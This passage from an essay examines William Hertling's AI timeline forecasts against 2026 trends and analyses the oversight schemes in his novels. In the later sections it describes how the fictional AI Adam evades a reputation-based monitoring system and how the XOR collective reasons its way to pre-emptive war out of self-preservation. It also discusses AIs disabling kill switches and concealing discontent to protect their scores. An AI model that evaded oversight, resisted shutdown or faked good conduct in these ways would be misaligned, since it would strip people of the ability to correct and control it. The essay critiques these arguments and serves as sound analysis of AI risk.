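Home computers can now do a wider range of tasks than Watson could, but they have fewer cores and less memory. The largest Threadripper has 96 cores, a thirtieth of Watson's total. Watson had 16 terabytes of memory, according to slides from IBM (2011), about 500 times as much as the 32 gigabytes on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card. Yet that card can run language models that answer difficult science questions and write programs. Hertling's date was about right for what a home computer can do, mainly because developers found better software and moved the work to graphics processors, which perform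 simple arithmetic far faster than the chips he plotted.

Hertling's implant forecast contains a mistake. He wanted a computer the size of a pencil eraser, a cube a quarter of an inch on each side, and his table reaches 0.12 cubic inches in 2030. But a cube of that volume is about half an inch on each side. A quarter-inch cube has a volume of 0.016 cubic inches, which his trend reaches in about 2039.

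### The forecasts of late 2026

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect AI to surpass people at AI research near the early end of Hertling's range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard of ability is higher than Hertling's, but it doesn't include the independent motives in his definition of strong AI.

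Their most important evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the AI developer Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

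The forecasts have also moved quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. They published the November update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Part of the group's method resembles Hertling's. Their August model estimates how much "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better software) would be enough to automate coding, and projects when developers will have it. But they base this requirement on the measured performance of AI systems, while Hertling used estimates of the brain. In their model, AI also speeds up research before it can replace the researchers, whereas in Hertling's take-off calculation it contributes nothing to its own improvement until it is complete.

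If human-level AI arrives in 2027, Hertling will deserve some credit, although his forecast was imprecise, with a range of 26 years. He would still be closer than the other speakers and most of the audience at a science-fiction panel shortly before he wrote the essay, who thought strong AI was fifty years away.

### Large laboratories and home computers

Hertling left supercomputers out of his trend because he did not own one and large numbers of enthusiasts could not use them. Companies have since built the leading AI systems on that kind of hardware. In November 2026, *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year, a rate that multiplies a budget by 64 in three years. Over the same period,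 a personal computer on Hertling's curve becomes about three times faster. This difference helps explain how AI could arrive early in his range even though desktop processors fell behind his schedule.

Software has also mattered more than Hertling allowed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Hardware improving at Hertling's rate would cut the cost of a fixed calculation by only about a third each year. Better algorithms and economic forces such as competition each account for part of the difference.

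New methods have also changed the pace of progress in a way that trends in processor speed could not have predicted. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models not trained to reason this way.

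Hertling's idea of a crowd with powerful home computers has partly come true through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which costs less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison uses models released up to August 2025, and the real gap may be longer because developers of small models often tune them for particular tests. The largest open models, such as GLM 5.2, still don't fit on the card. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a smaller model with GLM 5.2's abilities would run on it by late 2027.

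Running a model takes far less computing than training one. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 developers will have trained tens to hundreds of models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. The 39.7-million-MIPS computer that Hertling expected by 2025 would need about 80,000 years to train one such model, counting each instruction as an operation. A hundred thousand enthusiasts could in principle pool their machines and finish in ten months, but the computers would have to exchange data constantly, and home connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre. In practice, companies such as Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI trained most of the models that enthusiasts run at home.

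## The dangers he names and the safeguards his novels test

In a 2014 blog post defending Elon Musk, Hertling listed five ways in which AI could do harm. Musk had told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In the remarks, which Feld quotes at length, he compared building AI to summoning a demon that the summoner is sure he can control, and leaned towards regulatory oversight. Many people ridiculed him. Hertling agreed with Musk that the risk was real, though he did not think disaster was certain or expect armed robots, "despite the fiction I write". His five dangers were:

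- accidents, such as a programming bug that shuts down the power grid
- unintended side effects, such as an autonomous mining robot that harvests the foundations of buildings because its goal takes no account of people
- complex interactions, such as the one in which, he wrote, stock-trading AI nearly collapsed the financial markets
- deliberate decisions by an AI that sees humans as a threat, or is simply angry or vengeful
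- terrorism by people, who might program nanotechnology developed with AI to attack others

In the novels, ELOPe is a case of side effects and the Phage of complex interactions.

Hertling wrote that accidents and complex interactions had already happened and did not require human-level intelligence. He said programmers already failed to understand their own code, and AI programs were often even harder to inspect. His view had changed since early 2012, when he saw little danger in anything short of strong AI. He did not say whether side effects required human-level intelligence, but his mining robot could cause them with only a badly specified goal and a powerful drill.

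He thought speed and scale set AI apart from older risks. A financial meltdown could happen in seconds, and people would only find out afterwards. Bad decisions by a human doctor might affect a few dozen patients, while bad decisions by a medical AI installed in every hospital could affect hundreds of thousands.

The hospital example depends on every copy making the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of adopting a harmful treatment. If they choose independently, about ten will adopt it, and doctors there can see that patients elsewhere are doing better. If all 1,000 follow one AI with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 99% chance that none adopts it and a 1% chance that all do. The average harm is the same, but the bad outcome is about a hundred times larger and leaves no unaffected hospital for comparison. But one correction to the software would fix every copy.

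### The flash crash and the share of safety research

Hertling did not name the market event he meant, but his description fits the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US markets, published a joint account that September.

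By their account, a fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

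The crash is a good example of a complex interaction, but it did not clearly involve AI. The selling program followed a fixed rule and did not learn, and the regulators' explanation does not depend on the other firms' software being intelligent. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel, so human manipulation may also have played a part.

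Hertling concluded that people probably should not stop work on AI, because it could bring shorter working hours, longer lives and a healthier planet. But he thought almost all research effort was going into creating AI and very little into reducing its risks. He hoped Musk's prominence would attract more investment in safety.

He gave no figures for the imbalance. In 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research papers, which fits the description he gave more than a decade earlier. But papers are an imperfect measure of effort, because companies keep much of their work private and some papers cost far more to produce than others.

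### The reputation system

Musk wanted oversight, whereas Hertling's post asked only for more research. Hertling had already imagined a system of oversight in *The Last Firewall*. In *The Last Firewall Is Here*, Hertling (2013) wrote that the novel explores "the repercussions of using online social reputation as a form of governmental control". He was describing the novel's subject, not recommending the system as a policy.

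Warwick reports that by 2035 in the novel, there is one AI for every ten people, and AI drives 80% of the global economy. The most powerful AIs, known as Class IV, are a thousand times more intelligent than humans. Half the population is unemployed, but a guaranteed income funded by a tax on the AIs' earnings has ended poverty. People can increase their share by studying or volunteering.

Mike and Leon's Institute for Applied Ethics was set up after the war with the Phage. According to Fourmilab, the institute supervises the AIs it licenses and gives them incentives to act in line with human values. A companion system lets peers rate one another. The institute's enforcement teams investigate suspected violations.

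Hertling says the AIs in the fourth book live under a "rigid caste reputation system" in which only those that are trustworthy and contribute to human society gain power. A LibraryThing review of *The Last Firewall* explains that a high score lets an AI move up a class, which the reader thinks brings more processing power. An ambitious AI therefore has a reason to behave well, and reputation becomes an instrumental goal.

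Feld (2014) compares this arrangement with the three laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders. Asimov's laws have to be built into the robot correctly, but a reputation system is external, so it could in principle restrain an AI whose values nobody had managed to specify.

*The Reputation Web* (2015) puts as much hope in reputation as *The Last Firewall* does. It argues that people and machines with very different final goals would still adopt instrumental goals that benefit the whole system, because each would have to pursue its interests "within shared constraints". It proposes open-source, decentralised software that no central authority could control. Hertling's system has a central authority, the institute, which can send investigators but also gives an opponent a single organisation to attack.

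Suppose that under such a system an AI gains *G* by cheating and loses *L* if its reputation collapses. Let *p* be the chance that a cheat suffers that loss and *q* the chance that an honest AI suffers it through a mistaken judgement. The system deters cheating when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *G*. With invented values of 60% for *p*, 10% for *q*, 100 for *L* and 20 for *G*, the deterrent is 50, which is greater than the gain from cheating.

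Each part of the formula depends on an assumption about the AI's world. If others cannot see its conduct, *p* falls, and at 20% the deterrent is only 10. If the AI no longer depends on others for electricity and servers, it has less to lose, so *L* falls. If the judges are prejudiced or easily fooled, *p* and *q* move closer together, and good behaviour protects the AI less.

When a company's conduct is hard to see, damage to its reputation can come late. Mindplex's *Measuring what truly matters* recounts how a faulty automated system on Boeing's 737 MAX repeatedly forced planes' noses down, causing two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had not adequately told pilots about the system, and at first it suggested that they were at fault. Its reputation for safety suffered severely, but only after people had died. A similar delay could be too long with an AI powerful enough to seize control,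 because it might need to cheat only once.

The novel's system also discourages AIs from revealing information the institute needs. The LibraryThing reader notes that many AIs dislike the restrictions but keep quiet to protect their scores, so the institute could mistake fear for contentment. An AI that is waiting for a chance to rebel can also have the same spotless record as one that never will, and the system promotes both. Promotion gives them more power to misuse, which increases *G*.

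### How Adam gets around it

Adam, a Class IV AI, escapes the system by isolating himself from the global network. The system depends on other AIs being able to observe and rate an AI's conduct, and on that AI needing their approval to gain power. Neither condition holds once Adam is isolated.

But Adam cannot isolate himself completely if he wants to rule the world. Nearly 700 people die through their brain implants, and the cases look unrelated until Shizoko, an AI that specializes in network traffic, finds the connection. Monitoring still works to some extent, because Adam can hide his computing but not all of its effects. Enforcement is weaker, and the team the institute sends to investigate disappears.

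Adam also exploits the politics that support the institute. Its authority depends on the public accepting powerful AI in return for prosperity, and the People's Party is turning people against that bargain. According to a reader's review on the Goodreads page for *The Last Firewall*, Adam plans to use this anti-AI party to cause social collapse, after which AIs would rule. A reputation system cannot easily counter this because he is manipulating voters, whom the institute does not license.

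### Miami and the American ban

By the start of *The Turing Exception*, Adam has lost, but the settlement he attacked is breaking down. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, the US military destroys Miami with a nuclear weapon, killing millions of people, to stop a self-replicating mass of nanobots.

The United States bans all AI except systems of limited power that are wholly subordinate to human commands, and China joins the ban. Because most of the economy runs on AI, many people die. Millions of others, who had uploaded their minds to computers, are left in stasis because they cannot use the machines their minds run on. A global limit then reduces the remaining AIs to Class II, a fraction of their former intelligence. Catherine smuggles copies of AIs and uploaded people out of the United States to servers on the Canadian island where she lives.

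Readers disagree about the order of these events. In the Fourmilab review, Walker says the United States imposes the ban after Adam's attack and the worldwide limit follows Miami. The Goodreads review places the ban after Miami, when most Americans demand it. Another Goodreads reader says that AIs discover a shutdown command in their own code and attack humanity, and that the bans are a response. The order matters because a ban cannot have provoked an earlier attack. Walker's review is the most detailed of the three, but he is openly hostile to the ban and mocks its supporters as inhabitants of "Safetyland".

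### XOR's case for war

The XOR collective is named after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. As Hertling puts it in *The Turing Exception*, Earth has room for "AI or humans, but not both". The collective constantly simulates AI's chances of survival if AIs attack and if they do nothing. When attacking begins to look safer, it prepares for war.

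Hertling took this kind of reasoning seriously outside his novels. In his 2014 op-ed for Danaylov, he recommended *Computer One* by the novelist Warwick Collins, writing that it makes "a compelling argument" for why AI would probably try to wipe out humans pre-emptively. His post on Musk also mentions an AI that decides humans are a threat. But he did not say in either place that he shared XOR's view that AI and humans could not coexist.

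XOR's first premise is that humans threaten AI's survival. XOR has good grounds for this belief in the novel, since governments have already shut down or weakened many AIs. But a government that limits AIs may want to keep them working under control, and it has a strong reason not to destroy them all because so much of the economy depends on them.

The next premise is that the simulations are accurate enough to justify a war. They have to predict how governments, armies and other AIs will behave in an unprecedented conflict. Suppose XOR puts its chance of survival at 55% if it attacks and 50% if it waits. An error of a few points in either figure could reverse the decision. Waiting would also let XOR attack later, while a war would be very hard to call off once started. XOR should therefore require a clear margin before attacking, unless delay is making an attack less likely to succeed.

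It also assumes that attacking and doing nothing are the only choices. AIs might negotiate, move to countries that still accept them, or try to leave Earth. Walker asks what a crippled and enslaved AI could have left to negotiate about, but such an AI could ask for its freedom and its former abilities. Trust is the harder problem, because a government that promised to lift the restrictions could impose them again once AIs had given up their weapons. The reputation system could have helped if it had also held governments to their promises.

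XOR's name also leaves out the possibility that both sides lose. The war involves nuclear weapons, nanobots and electromagnetic pulses that destroy the electronics AIs need to run. XOR also treats AI as one side with a single interest, yet several AIs fight alongside the humans, and a higher chance that some AI survives does not mean a higher chance for each of them.

XOR's calculation gives no value to human lives. An AI that cared about people could accept all of XOR's probabilities and still refuse to attack. The argument for war therefore depends on a premise about survival and also on one about values, which the simulations cannot establish.

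### Does restriction provoke the war?

In the novel, restriction brings war closer. Traffic on XOR's hidden network surges after the Class II limit, and a Goodreads reader says the bans make AIs that already expected a war act sooner. But restriction isn't to blame for everything, since Adam tried to seize power under the milder reputation system, when a well-behaved AI could still rise to Class IV.

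XOR's method of calculation shows when a restriction would backfire. Suppose AIs have an 80% chance of survival if they wait and 60% if they attack. If a limit on their power reduces these figures to 50% and 30%, waiting is still better. If many AIs evade the limit, the figures might be 50% and 55%, and war becomes the better choice. A restriction is therefore most likely to provoke war when it frightens AIs without greatly weakening them. In the novel, the worldwide limit fails so badly that AI breaks out in the African desert and uses the abundant solar power there to begin converting the Earth into computing material.

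A novelist decides how well such a limit works, so the plot cannot show how often real limits would provoke a war. The calculation also applies only to AIs that value their own survival and can plan a war, so a government could limit AI before it had those traits without provoking one.

### Kill switches

The same reasoning applies to the shutdown command that AIs find in their code. While the command works, it makes an attack less likely to succeed. Once the AIs have disabled it, it no longer protects anyone, but it is still evidence that humans were prepared to kill them.

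In 2026, US legislators, including Representative Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would force technology companies to build a kill switch into their systems. The Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill.

In *The Last Firewall*, the kill switch is simpler: people keep a red baseball bat wherever there are more than a dozen computers, to remind AIs that one person can start smashing the machines. This might work against an AI confined to one room, but not against one with copies around the world.

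An internet kill switch would act on a much larger scale. Danaylov lists it first among the "ways to minimize the danger of AI" that he and Hertling discussed in 2015, but does not say in his summary whether Hertling favoured it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a global internet shutdown as a last resort against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Vermeer also examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a specialised AI to fight the rogue. All three options have uncertain chances of success and could cause serious collateral damage.

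Hertling's novels suggest how much damage a shutdown could do. The public remembers the aftermath of the war with the Phage as the "Year of No Internet", and by 2035 the economy depends even more heavily on connected AIs. Turning off the network would have stopped Adam from reaching people through their implants, but he would have kept running because he had already cut himself off from it. The shutdown would also have disconnected AIs such as Shizoko, who first noticed the pattern in the killings.
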